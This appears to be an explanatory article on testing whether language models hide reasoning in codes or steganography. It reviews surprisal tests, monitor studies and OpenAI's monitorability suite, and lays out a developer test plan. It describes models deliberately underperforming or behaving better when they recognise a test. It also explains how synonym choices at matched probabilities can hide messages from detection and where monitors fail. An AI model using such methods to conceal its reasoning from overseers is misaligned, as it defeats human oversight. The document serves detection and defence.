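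Steganography can avoid this kind of detection altogether. Suppose a sentence has room for either of two synonyms, and the reference gives each a probability of 50%. Either word has a surprisal of one bit, so the model can hide one bit of a message in the choice without making the text any less probable. The message becomes detectable only if the writer is careless about matching the reference's probabilities. If one synonym has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, ordinary writing has an average surprisal of 0.47 bits per choice. Using the two equally often to encode a random message raises that average to 1.74 bits. Over a hundred such choices, the excess would be 127 bits, enough to notice.

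Even that calculation assumes that the tester knows how often the model would normally choose each word. Anwar and colleagues point out that classical methods for detecting steganography need a similar baseline from text without hidden messages, which they consider infeasible to obtain for a model's reasoning. Reasoning models already use odd words and broken grammar for no apparent purpose, so unusual text is weak evidence of a hidden message.

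A tester can also ask a language model whether anything in the text looks suspicious. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, models could not hide even short messages from a monitor under standard conditions, but they succeeded when they had an unmonitored scratchpad and could agree on a scheme in advance. In the 2026 tests by Schulz and colleagues, the prompt supplied the scheme, and some models got messages past the monitor, GPT-5-mini, which was given only the one or two sentences that carried the message.

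Those schemes used features such as capital letters, spacing, line breaks and bold type. A program can standardise most of these without affecting the meaning, and the developer can then check whether the model's answer changes. This takes less computation than paraphrasing and is less likely to damage a good argument. Standardising would not help with arbitrary choices that carry content, such as the names of variables in a program, which Schulz and colleagues think monitors should examine closely.

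### OpenAI's monitorability suite

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a broader approach. Its suite has 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, and it measures whether a monitor can work out specific facts about a model's behaviour. There are three types:

- In intervention tests, the researchers change something, such as adding a hint to the question, and check whether the monitor can find the reason for the change in the model's answers.
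- In process tests, experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.
- In outcome-property tests, the researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

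If a model started reasoning about a hint in a code its monitor couldn't read, the monitor would miss the hint and the score would fall. The score could be the same if the model left that reasoning unwritten. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that monitoring can fail because the relevant information is missing from the reasoning or because it is written in a form the monitor can't understand. A developer could tell these cases apart by rerunning the test with a monitor that can decode the text, or by applying the dependence tests.

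The suite could also miss encoded reasoning in a model that is fluent in a code. The score wouldn't change if the monitor could read the code, if the model used the code only for a subject outside the 24 environments, or if the model wrote about the hint in English while encoding something else.

Noise can also make a model seem to be increasingly hiding its reasoning. In an intervention test, the researchers collect 30 answers with a change and 30 without it. About half of the changes that have no real effect will seem to have one by chance, and a monitor can't find the reason for an effect that doesn't exist. OpenAI had seen the score on one test fall late in a reinforcement learning run, as it might if a model were learning to hide its reasoning, but Guan and colleagues showed that this fall was an artefact. They now use 60% of the answers to decide whether an effect is large enough to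 count and the other 40% to calculate the score.

OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy". This helped the monitor, mainly because the models revealed more in their new reasoning than in their replies. The same method could help with a coded passage, because the model that wrote it may be the one best able to translate it.

### How rare cases swamp a good test

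Suppose that 10 out of a million transcripts contain encoded reasoning, and that a test detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That accuracy would be excellent for any test described here.

```
real cases flagged       10 × 0.99        = 9.9
false alarms             999,990 × 0.001  ≈ 1,000
share of alarms that are real  9.9 / 1,010 ≈ 1%
```

In one million transcripts, the developer would get about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones. Counting alarms wouldn't help either, because the number of false alarms would vary by about 32 from one million transcripts to the next, and an extra ten would not stand out. But if the model used a code habitually, with encoded reasoning in 1% of transcripts, there would be 9,900 real alarms and 990 false ones. Text tests are therefore much better at detecting habitual encoded reasoning than occasional use.

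A second test can reduce the number of transcripts that people have to read. If it kept a hypothetical 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, about 9 real cases and 50 false alarms would remain. But the two tests may make the same mistakes. For example, a text test would flag a protein sequence in a biology problem as unusual, and a dependence test would flag it too if the answer depends on it.

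Developers also have to measure a test's false-alarm rate before they can rely on it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need to run the test on about 3,000 transcripts without encoded reasoning and get no alarms. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises an ability test could deliberately do badly. This is easiest when the test relies on prompting alone. Fine-tuning the model on correct examples makes it harder, because training pushes the model directly towards the right output. But fine-tuning may also teach the model an ability it didn't have, so the number of training steps matters as well as the final score.

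When dependence tests use reasoning from real work, they are less affected by the model suspecting a test, because it wrote the reasoning before the tester changed it to measure the effect on the answer. A text test can run on the same transcripts, so the developer can compare its alarm rates in formal evaluations and in ordinary use. A higher rate in ordinary use might mean that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, though real users also submit many more odd strings than test designers do.

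OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its test suite. It also expects that as models become better behaved, they will misbehave less in tests, leaving fewer cases for a monitor to catch. The tests that involve no misbehaviour would still work, but OpenAI doesn't know how well they predict failures in real use.

### A test plan for a developer

The plan below starts with models that the developer has deliberately trained to use codes. Without such known cases, finding nothing could mean either that the model doesn't use codes or that the tests don't work.

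| Stage | What to do | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare known cases | Train copies of the model to reason in ROT13, in a private codebook and in a steganographic scheme, and check that the later tests catch them | Weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Measure ability | Test translation and useful reasoning in codes from common to invented, then hidden calculation in tasks with many arbitrary choices | Ordinary output for prompting; fine-tuning for a stronger test |
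| Check dependence during training | At regular intervals, remove, paraphrase and replace the reasoning on problems that the model can't solve without it | Raw reasoning, the ability to insert edited reasoning, and preferably answer probabilities |
| Track monitorability | Run OpenAI's suite at the same intervals, with weak and strong monitors | Raw reasoning |
| Scan real use | Flag improbable passages, decode the standard codes and standardise the formatting | Raw reasoning |
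| Investigate alarms | Ask the model for a translation, test it, alter single values and decode the activations | Raw reasoning; weights for the activations |

Where answer probabilities aren't available, a tester can sample many answers and compare accuracy, but this is slower. If accuracy drops from 90% to 85%, the tester needs about 330 answers in each condition to distinguish the drop from chance.

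In the last stage, the developer should check the model's translation, for example by replacing the coded passage with the English version and seeing whether the model still reaches the same answer. If it does, but unrelated English of the same length doesn't produce that answer, the translation probably includes the information the model needed. The model could still leave out something that affects its later actions but not this answer, so the developer should repeat the check on those actions.

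Outside testers can carry out the whole plan only on models with public weights. For most closed models, they get only ordinary output and sometimes access to a fine-tuning service. This largely limits them to ability tests, and they depend on the developer for anything that needs raw reasoning. OpenAI has released most of its suite and says it will publish results for future frontier reasoning models in their system cards.
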